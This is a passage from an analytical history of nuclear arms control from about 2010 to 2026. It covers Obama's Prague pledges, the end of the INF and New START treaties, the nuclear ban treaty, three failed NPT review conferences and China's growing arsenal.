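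On the day of the Berlin speech, Putin called the Soviet decision to sign the INF Treaty incomprehensible, because other states were developing the kind of missiles it banned. Two days later his chief of staff, Sergei Ivanov, said Russia could not keep to the treaty "endlessly". OSW thought these remarks were partly a threat meant to gain concessions on missile defence, but that Russia wanted to be free of the treaty anyway because several Asian states had missile programmes. The treaty bound only the United States and some former Soviet republics, so it too left other states unconstrained.

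Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to detect Russia's breach, and it could not publish much of that evidence. Biden complained in 2017 that Russia would not engage constructively on returning to compliance. The violation also gave sceptical senators a strong argument against any new treaty, since Russia was apparently breaking an old one.

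### Abolition after Crimea

On 5 April 2014, five years after the Prague speech, Perkovich wrote that the idea of eliminating nuclear weapons had "nearly evaporated from international politics". Besides Crimea and the Republican senators, he blamed France's determination to keep its weapons, the growing arsenals of India and Pakistan, and the failure of states such as Brazil and South Africa to support stricter non-proliferation rules in return for Obama's initiatives.

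Perkovich also explained why Putin might see abolition as a clever American plot. If nuclear weapons were abolished, NATO could be more confident that its conventional forces would eventually defeat Russia's. The country with the strongest conventional forces has less to lose from abolition than its rivals do. An American president can't easily overcome this problem by setting a good example, because a sincere offer to disarm would worry Russia just as much as an insincere one.

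But Perkovich did not conclude that nuclear weapons had become more useful to NATO. If Russia moved into Estonia or Latvia and NATO used a nuclear weapon first, Russian retaliation would probably hurt those countries more than the invasion had. He thought governments often relied on nuclear weapons and neglected diplomacy and ordinary defences, then faced threats too small to justify a nuclear war. He therefore recommended that they plan as if the weapons did not exist.

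He thought the United States and Russia would not go below about 1,000 deployed weapons each unless they and China cooperated much more. If so, the Berlin offer was close to the limit of what arms control could achieve between rivals. He added that if Russia gained from its attack on Ukraine, weaker states would value nuclear weapons more. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders.

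### The review of 2016

Russia was unwilling to negotiate, so in Obama's last year his staff looked for steps he could take without a treaty. In June 2016 Ben Rhodes, his deputy national security adviser, told the Arms Control Association (2016) that these might include cutting the reserve of stored warheads, reducing the role of nuclear weapons in American policy and lowering the risk of accidental use. Press reports in July also mentioned a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, smaller modernisation budgets and a Security Council resolution. IENE's *US Plans to Review Options on Nuclear Policy* (2016) included two more options, extending New START and delaying a new nuclear cruise missile.

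The no-first-use pledge, which the administration had declined to make in 2010, was the most far-reaching of these ideas. If North Korea invaded South Korea or attacked it with chemical weapons, for example, the United States would respond with conventional forces alone unless North Korea used a nuclear weapon. Obama could have made the pledge on his own authority.

The National Security Council discussed the no-first-use pledge in July. Sonne, Lubold and Lee reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that John Kerry, by then secretary of state, raised allies' concerns and that the defense secretary, Ash Carter, also objected. The energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, opposed the pledge too. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea had expressed reservations, and Germany was also worried. By September Obama seemed likely to drop the idea. His advisers had argued that it could undermine allies and embolden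 Russia and China, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

Allies had no formal vote on U.S. nuclear policy, but extended deterrence works only if they believe in it. Japan and South Korea faced a North Korea that regularly threatened them and tested two nuclear devices in 2016 alone. Brookings' *Before moving to no first use, think about Northeast Asia* warned that any sign of U.S. wavering would raise both allies' worst fears, even though the United States had many non-nuclear ways to respond to an attack.

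Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed for Dalton, Kuo and Tang's *Assessing Obama's Nuclear Legacy* (2016), thought that Obama's talk of a nuclear-free world, together with North Korea's progress, had made Japan and South Korea ask for more visible protection. The United States tried to reassure them with displays such as flights by B-2 bombers. Dalton believed these displays had probably given North Korea more reason to build weapons and China more reason to modernise its own.

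The main disagreement was whether the United States could deter conventional, chemical and biological attacks without nuclear threats. Biden thought it could. Nine days before leaving office, he said it was hard to imagine a plausible case in which American first use would be necessary or make sense (White House, *Remarks by the Vice President on Nuclear Security*, 2017). He said that he and Obama believed the arsenal's sole purpose should be to deter and retaliate against nuclear attack. Roberts thinks deterring non-nuclear attacks without nuclear threats had become harder since 2010, because Congress had capped defence spending in 2011, the conventional balance with Russia and China had worsened, and the chemical and biological threat had grown.

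Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund had already blamed Obama's own appointees in March 2016, in Defense One's *Is That All There Is?*. He accused Pentagon officials of opposing and even mocking the president's goals. To show that they had not considered alternatives, he cited a hearing at which the Navy and Air Force secretaries knew of no detailed study of giving up part of the triad. Roberts rejects this account and says the State, Defense and Energy departments all opposed no-first-use. He was defending decisions he had helped to make, but press reports from 2016 support him on this point. Obama had the authority to overrule his cabinet and chose not to.

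Some of the smaller options went ahead. In September 2016 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2310, which called on states to ratify the CTBT. Obama also retired about 500 more warheads, but he left the modernisation programme in place. Roberts calls that programme the hardest part of the legacy for the officials who cared most about the Prague agenda.

### The Prague pledges in January 2017

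In its last weeks the administration published its own tally of what it had done, and outside experts had been making theirs for months.

| Pledge made in Prague | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| Reduce the role of nuclear weapons | Partly kept: narrower policies in 2010 and 2013, but no sole-purpose or no-first-use declaration |
| Agree a new treaty with Russia, then cut further | First half kept: New START in force, no second treaty |
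| Ratify the CTBT | Not kept: the Senate never voted |
| Negotiate an end to producing fissile material for weapons | Not kept: negotiations had not begun |
| Strengthen the NPT | Mixed: an agreed plan in 2010, but no agreed document in 2015 |
| Impose real consequences on states that break the rules | Mixed: a deal limiting Iran's programme, but four more North Korean tests |
| Set up an international fuel bank | Funded, not yet open |
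| Secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years | Much material removed, but deadline missed |
| Host a nuclear security summit within a year | Kept, with three further summits |
| Keep an effective arsenal while others have nuclear weapons | Kept, with replacements planned for missiles, submarines and bombers |

The work on nuclear material produced the most tangible results. The White House counted more than four tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium removed from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for more than 160 weapons. Sixteen countries and Taiwan had given up all they held, and none was left in Latin America, Central Europe or Southeast Asia. Cirincione objected that tons of material in 25 countries were still not secure and that the summits had set no binding universal standards. Russia did not attend the last summit, complaining that the United States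 was trying to play the leading role, according to Time.

Doyle called the 2015 agreement with Iran the brightest spot on Obama's record. Iran removed two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. It also filled the core of a reactor with concrete and accepted extensive inspections. But the Senate had not approved the agreement as a treaty, so a later president could abandon it more easily, and Donald Trump had already promised to dismantle it.

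The American stockpile shrank less than many supporters had hoped, falling by 1,255 warheads between 2009 and September 2016, to 4,018. Brookings' *The vice president's farewell on nuclear security* cites Hans Kristensen's observation that this was the smallest reduction under any president since the Cold War. However, it was about 24% of the stockpile Obama inherited, slightly more than Doyle's figure of 23% for Bill Clinton, though George W. Bush had cut the stockpile by half. Another 2,800 retired American warheads were waiting to be dismantled, and Congress had twice refused Obama's request for money to speed up the work.

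Dalton called his verdict "glass half-empty", but thought expectations had probably been too high from the start. Makoto Takahashi, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, feared that Obama's legacy might be little more than symbolic, but dismissed most accusations of hypocrisy because Obama had always said that progress would be slow.

According to Roberts, the administration presented the test ban treaty (CTBT) to senators as a way to make the United States safer, while some campaigners promoted it as a step towards disarmament. He believes the campaigners' message was one reason Senate opposition hardened in 2010 and 2011. If he is right, the goal of abolition, which had won Obama goodwill at the NPT conference, lost him support for the treaty that many of the governments there most wanted him to ratify.

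## The states without nuclear weapons turn to a ban, 2010–2026

Most governments have no nuclear weapons and took no part in the talks between Washington and Moscow. After 2010 they waited for the nuclear powers to carry out the 64-point plan, which set no deadline for eliminating warheads. Godsberg noted at the time, in *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document*, that much of the plan's language was weaker than in earlier versions. By early 2013 a second round of cuts still hadn't happened, and some governments began looking for steps they could take without the nuclear powers.

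### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

In 2010 the parties to the NPT also expressed deep concern about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway held a conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico followed with one in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria with one in Vienna that December. Attendance grew from roughly 130 governments to nearly 160. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from the first two, but the United States and Britain sent delegations to Vienna.

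In Oslo, delegates discussed whether anyone could help the survivors of a nuclear explosion, since the blast would destroy nearby hospitals and fallout would keep rescuers away. The later conferences added the effects on climate and food supplies, the harm done by nuclear tests and the risk of accidents. These subjects gave governments without nuclear weapons a stronger claim to be heard. They have no warheads to negotiate over, but a nuclear war between other countries could ruin their harvests.

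*NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus* (Kimball and Reif, 2015) reports that 159 countries at the 2015 NPT conference endorsed a statement that nobody could adequately deal with the effects of a nuclear detonation. The French ambassador replied that other states were overstating the risk of accidental use and that nobody had learned anything new about the humanitarian effects in decades. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director of disarmament, found it "quite shocking" that some nuclear powers saw the initiative as a public relations exercise.

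In Vienna, Austria had also issued what became the Humanitarian Pledge, a promise to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". No treaty banned nuclear weapons outright, as treaties already did for biological and chemical weapons. By the end of the 2015 conference, 107 countries had joined the pledge, though they disagreed about what it required. Kmentt said that month that it was not yet clear what the initiative would become. Some campaigners were more definite. Ray Acheson argued that negotiations on a ban should begin without delay, "even without the participation of the nuclear-armed states", as Common Dreams (2015) reported.

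### A treaty that nobody could veto

*A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots* (Egel 2025), a review of Egeland's book, describes how a model convention from 1996 made no progress at first but later gave campaigners and governments a basis for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. The Obama administration had urged its NATO allies to vote against the plan.

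Unlike the NPT conferences, the General Assembly decides by vote and gives nobody a veto. This made a treaty possible, but the states that would have to give something up could stay away. All nine nuclear-armed states did, and so did every NATO member except the Netherlands. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification.

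Members of the treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. To join, a NATO country that hosts American bombs would therefore have to send them back, and any ally would have trouble reconciling membership with a policy that relies on American nuclear threats.

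A nuclear-armed state can join the ban treaty before it has disarmed if it takes its weapons out of service at once and destroys them by a set deadline. In 2022 the parties set that deadline at ten years. The parties would also choose an international authority to negotiate and verify the "irreversible elimination" of the state's nuclear programme, according to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The negotiators left verification, one of the hardest parts of abolition, largely for later. They could hardly have settled the details without warheads to inspect or access to warhead designs, but the treaty does not resolve a government's doubts about whether abolition can be verified.

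By the end of November 2026 the TPNW had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Fewer governments have taken each step towards a binding commitment: 159 endorsed the humanitarian statement, 122 voted for the treaty and 75 have accepted it as binding.

### Stigma first, disarmament later

The TPNW's supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon. They wanted to make nuclear weapons disreputable, so that banks would stop lending to the companies that build them and voters in allied countries would object to hosting them. Governments would then find it harder to justify the weapons and eventually to keep them.

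Their model was the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined it but largely stopped using these mines for many years. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because armies had other ways to do what landmines did, whereas nuclear-armed states believe that nothing else protects them as well. As fear of Russia grew, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty.

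Supporters also think that relying on deterrence forever is reckless. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the TPNW's first review conference, said that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without ever using them, by design or accident, "defies credibility". If the chance of nuclear use is 1% a year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 10%. Nobody knows the real figure, which is why the French ambassador's claim about accidents matters so much. Defenders of deterrence also have to compare this risk with the risk of large conventional wars in a world without nuclear weapons, which is no easier to estimate.

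### The nuclear powers' case for gradual steps

When negotiators adopted the TPNW, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join. They argued that a ban could not eliminate a single weapon if it ignored the reasons states rely on deterrence. They said governments had to ease the conflicts that lead states to rely on it and proceed through steps such as the CTBT, an end to producing fissile material for weapons, and further verified cuts.

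This argument has strengths. Warheads have disappeared only when their owners decided to dismantle them, sometimes after negotiating with a rival. A campaign based on public shame also works better in democracies. Voters in Germany or the Netherlands can press their governments to send American bombs home, but Russians and North Koreans can do little about their governments' weapons. If the campaign succeeded only in democracies, their rivals would gain an advantage.

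The nuclear powers create many of the conditions they cite as reasons not to disarm. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine and then cited poor security. The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022), from a Canadian disarmament group, describes how the five powers insisted that year, 77 years after Hiroshima, that disarmament measures were premature.

They have also resisted the gradual steps. In 2022 China was ready to block the NPT conference over a moratorium on producing fissile material, and France had references to no first use removed. Britain kept out a promise never to threaten states without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers rejected any benchmarks or timelines. In 2026 the five worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball. The United Nations' list of deletions includes a successor to New START,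 a production moratorium and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Kimball adds that the five would not even accept a call to begin "negotiations on disarmament". This record makes it hard to believe that the nuclear powers were waiting to take gradual steps, though a government can reasonably prefer such steps to a ban.

### Three NPT conferences without agreement

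While some states were building the TPNW, the NPT's own review conferences failed three times in a row.

| Conference | Wording in dispute | Who would not give way | Disarmament in the last draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | How to convene a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States, Britain and Canada | Encouragement to Washington and Moscow to start talks "at an early date" |
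| August 2022 | Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops occupied | Russia | No benchmarks, targets or timelines |
| May 2026 | A statement that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons | The United States and Iran | A call for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks |

The 2015 dispute arose because the Middle East conference promised in 2010 had never met. Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States had been ready to accept everything else in the draft. But the disarmament sections had angered many other governments. Speaking for 49 states, Kmentt complained of "a reality gap, a credibility gap, a confidence gap, and a moral gap" between the nuclear powers and the rest. Kimball and Reif thought one or more states might have blocked the document over disarmament even if governments had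 settled the Middle East question.

In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement. Accounts differ on which words it could not accept. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *2022 NPT Review Conference* (2022) points to a passage on the need for Ukrainian authorities to control the plant, while The Ploughshares Monitor cites a report that Russia objected to a mention of Ukraine's "internationally recognized borders". According to Mukhatzhanova's *10th NPT Review Conference* (2022), every other government was prepared to adopt the draft, although most found it disappointing.

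The 2026 conference met during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international inspection. American diplomats insisted on the sentence about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. Do Hung Viet, the conference president, had cut the text from 13 pages to eight in search of a compromise, but he decided not to put it forward because he saw that there was no consensus. The United States then proposed adopting only the section on improving future reviews, but Russia and China objected.

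### Whether the regional quarrels were the real cause

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the three conferences and that future ones should not focus on such issues. The record of 2022 supports this view. Russia's war prevented agreement that year, even though states that badly wanted disarmament were willing to accept a document with very little of it.

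Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming Iran for the latest failure hides how modest the draft already was and how much else divided the parties. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause but doubts that settling it would have been enough. Viet had dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The cuts upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. According to Sethi and Samudra (2026), a passage on nuclear sharing, the practice of basing one state's nuclear weapons in another, was cut to a mention of "existing and evolving" arrangements and then removed. Less than two months before the conference opened, France had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners.

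Regional quarrels do not always prevent agreement. Chatham House recalls that in 1985, with arsenals near their peak and only four years after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus. In 2010 Egypt and the United States compromised over the Middle East. Since then, the major powers have become less willing to make concessions for the sake of an agreed document. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Panda says the main cause of division among the treaty's members is growing discord among the nuclear powers, chiefly Russia, the United States and China. That explanation fits 2022 and 2026 better than 2015, when the three governments that objected were close allies.

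The regional quarrels therefore explain why the parties adopted nothing in 2022 and probably why they adopted nothing in 2026, though the explanation is less certain for 2015. They do not explain why the drafts required so little of the five nuclear powers, which cooperated on that subject even while they quarrelled about almost everything else. If Russia had accepted the text in 2022, or Iran and the United States had compromised in 2026, the states without nuclear weapons would have had an agreed document but no new commitment to reduce arsenals by a set date.

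The dispute over disarmament also affects how states interpret the NPT. In its closing statement in 2026, the United States said, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty", according to InDepthNews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises regardless. So far, those states largely have. No state has left the NPT since North Korea in 2003, and Chatham House still considers the treaty's record against the spread of nuclear weapons impressive. The nuclear powers can point to that record, but it owes at least as much to other states' restraint as to the nuclear powers' gradual approach.

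### The ban treaty's first review

The parties to the TPNW held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, but 46 countries that had neither signed nor ratified the treaty attended as observers, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus.

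The parties to the ban treaty found it easier to agree without the nuclear powers. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" in their declaration. They also called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of their weapons as militaries add AI to command and warning systems. Negotiators at the NPT conference in May had removed a reference to human control from the draft.

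The most practical decision was to set up a UN-managed programme for people harmed by nuclear explosions, including more than 2,000 tests. It will match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer help. The parties put off creating an international trust fund, so the programme has no lasting source of money.

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), said that the conference had influenced even the absent nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier. During the conference, the French National Assembly voted to expand support for people affected by French tests in Algeria and French Polynesia, ICAN reported. The timing fits Parke's claim, but she offered no evidence that either government acted because of the TPNW. Helping victims also has much wider support than banning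 the weapons. In October 2025 a UN committee voted 170 to 4, with 5 abstentions, to hold a meeting on assistance to victims and environmental clean-up, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

Stigma is less evident in the countries where the strategy most depended on it. Sweden, a leading advocate of disarmament during the Cold War, never joined the TPNW. It entered NATO in 2024, and its prime minister said the country might allow nuclear weapons on its soil in wartime. Germany told the 2026 NPT conference that it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the European Union, according to IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers against nuclear weapons. ICAN's German branch complained that the government had offered no new disarmament initiative.

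## The end of the treaties and the growth of arsenals, 2017–2026

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, two treaties still limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty, on land-based intermediate-range missiles, ended in August 2019, and New START, on long-range forces, ended in February 2026. Over the same years China, which belonged to neither treaty, more than doubled its arsenal.

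### The posture review of 2018

In its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, the Trump administration argued that Russia and China had been building up their forces while the United States reduced its own. It kept nuclear abolition as a distant aim but said it would not ask the Senate to ratify the CTBT. It also widened the "extreme circumstances" in which a president might use nuclear weapons first. These now included large non-nuclear attacks on the population, on infrastructure, or on the systems that control nuclear forces and warn of attack.

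The Pentagon also asked for a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Its planners feared that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a war with NATO, believing that an American president with only very powerful weapons would not dare to respond. Critics answered that the United States already had low-yield bombs, and that a president might be too willing to use a small weapon. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 25 of the submarine warheads are now in service. They add that the cruise missile, still in development, breaks a 1992 American pledge and could lead to the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996.

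Biden had favoured a sole-purpose policy as vice president, but his own review in October 2022 left it out, as Obama's had.

### How the INF Treaty ended

Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. His officials cited the 9M729, the cruise missile behind the 2014 accusation, which Russia had since deployed. They also complained that China had built a large force of land-based missiles, most of them in the banned range. Russia claimed that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, just short of that range, and argued that the launchers at the American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors.

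The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. On 18 August the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, firing it from the same general type of launcher as the American ones in Romania. American officials had always said that the Romanian launchers lacked the equipment to fire such missiles. The test made Russia's complaint about those launchers harder to dismiss, though it did not disprove the American claim.

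The treaty might have ended even if Russia had complied with it. By 2018 American officials were objecting, as Putin had in 2013, that it put their own country at a disadvantage by leaving other states free to build the missiles it banned.

Putin then promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had none. NATO governments dismissed the promise because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with a conventional payload. Russia dropped its promise in August 2025, and by the end of the year it appeared to have moved the Oreshnik into Belarus.

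### New START from extension to suspension

Trump's first administration was reluctant to extend New START because the treaty left out China and all short-range weapons. Its negotiators invited China to talks in Vienna in June 2020, but China did not attend. That October, Russia offered a one-year extension with a freeze on all warheads each side possessed, including those in storage. Obama had hoped to limit all warheads in a second treaty. The Americans wanted to define and verify the freeze, but Russia refused, and the talks ended.

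On 3 February 2021, two days before New START would have expired, the Biden administration and the Russian government extended it by five years, the maximum it allowed. The extension did not require a vote in the US Senate. The two governments also began talks on strategic stability. They met three times before the United States broke off the talks over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

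Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, arguing that sanctions and closed airspace kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said that Western governments could not seek Russia's strategic defeat and also expect to inspect its nuclear bases. He accused them of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and he wanted British and French weapons taken into account.

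New START had no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but neither government could now inspect the other's forces on site. In their last full data exchange, in September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. Inspections had continued after Russia annexed Crimea, but not during its later war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

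In November 2023 Putin also withdrew Russia's 2000 ratification of the CTBT. He presented this as parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Russia remained a signatory, and its officials said it would test only if the United States did.

### Putin's offer and the expiry

New START allowed only one extension, so the two governments needed a new arrangement by 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the balance. Trump told reporters that it sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed.

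Accounts differ on what happened to the offer. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports Moscow's complaint that Washington never replied. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down and let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. Trump had more than four months to accept, so the outcome was deliberate either way.

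Trump called New START badly negotiated and proposed a better treaty, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a "new era" of arms control that included China. The Russian newspaper Kommersant made fun of this in its headline *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), or "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good". According to *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the failure to extend the treaty on American readiness to use the country's reserve capability, meaning the warheads it could add to its missiles.

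It is hard to say how much the United States gave up. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded days after the treaty expired, Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that the offer kept the numbers "without any of the definitions or the verification". His example was the Oreshnik, which Putin could treat as an intercontinental missile or an intermediate-range one as it suited him. An unverified promise would have restrained Russia only as far as Russia wished. But Russia had less to gain than the United States from breaking it, because it had fewer stored warheads to load.

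| Strategic warheads, January 2026 (estimates) | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On ballistic missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 |
| At bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| In storage | 1,830 | 810 |

These figures come from Kristensen and Korda. They estimate that Russia's missiles alone carried 46 more warheads than the treaty's ceiling of 1,550, which was still in force that month. That is weak evidence of cheating, because estimates of Russian forces vary by much more than 46. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda put it nearer 4,400. Inspections could once have reduced this uncertainty.

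### Uploading, testing and missile defence since February 2026

According to DeCamp, there was no sign by late September 2026 that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Lewis and his co-host Aaron Stein had discussed reports that the two countries had made a handshake agreement in Abu Dhabi to stay within the limits for six months, but American officials denied that any such agreement existed.

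The lack of visible change is only modest evidence of restraint. The missiles on American submarines carry an average of four or five warheads but can hold eight, and a crew could load more in port without outsiders knowing. Each of the 400 land-based missiles carries one warhead, but half could carry up to three. The US Navy also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines to comply with New START. Reopening all 56 would make room for roughly 250 more warheads, at the usual four or five per missile. Congress has already provided money to reopen tubes and ordered the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to the land-based missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

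Nuclear testing is again in dispute. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said these tests would not involve nuclear explosions. American officials have also accused China of resuming nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials quietly discussed the accusation on the sidelines of international meetings during 2026. No country except North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998. But although the United States, Russia and China have signed the CTBT, none of them is bound by a ratification, and a single test by one could give the others a reason to follow.

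The largest change in missile defence came in January 2025, before the treaty expired, when Trump ordered a shield against all kinds of missile attack on the United States, including attacks from Russia and China, not only from North Korea or Iran. The project, later named Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in space, and in May 2025 Trump put its cost at $175 billion. Many engineers doubt that it can stop a large attack, but Russian and Chinese planners cannot assume it will fail. When Putin made his offer in September 2025, he said that American missile defence, and space-based interceptors in particular, could upset the balance.

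### Nine arsenals in January 2026

The world's nuclear forces in January 2026 looked like this, by the estimates of Kristensen and Korda:

| Country | Deployed | Stored | Stockpile | Stockpile change in a year | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 0 | 1,342 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | +91 | 1,020 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | +20 | 0 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 0 | 80 |
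| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | +10 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | +10 | 0 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | +131 | 2,442 |

Including retired warheads, the total was 12,187. Russia and the United States held about 83% of the stockpiled weapons. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed weapons were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

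Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 warheads added to stockpiles, mostly because of a revised count of its short-range weapons. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40.

The number of retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement shrank by about 265 during the year, which kept the world total falling. At that pace, none would be left in about nine years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes the estimates, expects the world total to start rising before then, because dismantlement is slowing while deployment of new weapons speeds up (SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026)).

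### China's expansion

China had about 260 warheads in 2016 and has about 620 now. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China added about 20 warheads in 2025, down from roughly 100 the year before, though one year's estimate is weak evidence about the trend.

China's launchers have multiplied faster than its warheads. In 2021 American researchers studying satellite images found more than 300 new silos in three fields in the country's north and west. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos, but there is no public evidence that any of these missiles carry nuclear warheads.

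China is also shortening the time it needs to launch its nuclear missiles. It traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. It now has at least three early-warning satellites. According to the Pentagon, they can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to commanders within three or four minutes. Ground radars would then confirm it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders might have time to launch their own missiles before losing them. Launching on warning would protect the force, but it also exposes China to the danger of a false alarm, which the United States and Russia have lived with for decades.

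The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires. In November 2025 it reaffirmed its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Outside analysts have offered several explanations for the buildup.

One explanation for China's buildup is that it fears losing its ability to retaliate. Suppose China had 60 warheads able to reach the United States and an American first strike destroyed 90% of them. The remaining six would face 44 American interceptors. Silos help with this problem even if many are empty, because an attacker who does not know which ones hold missiles would have to target them all. Hitting 300 silos with two warheads each would take 600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think China's early-warning system and its few deployed warheads would be meant to strengthen its ability to strike back.

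Another explanation concerns Taiwan. If China's nuclear force were strong enough to make an American president fear escalation, China could use its conventional forces more freely in a war over the island. A third explanation is more political than military. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a general sign of strength that will persuade the United States to accept China as an equal.

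The weapons fit the first explanation best. China knows how to put several warheads on each silo-based missile, and probably would have done so if it wanted as many warheads as possible, but Kristensen and Korda think it has not. But a force that can survive an attack would also be useful in a crisis over Taiwan and would bring prestige, so satellite images cannot show why China is building one. China may well have several motives. If fear of American defences is the main one, a limit on those defences might slow the buildup. It would do much less if China's leaders mainly want more freedom to act over Taiwan or great-power status.

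### Russia, the United States, Britain and France

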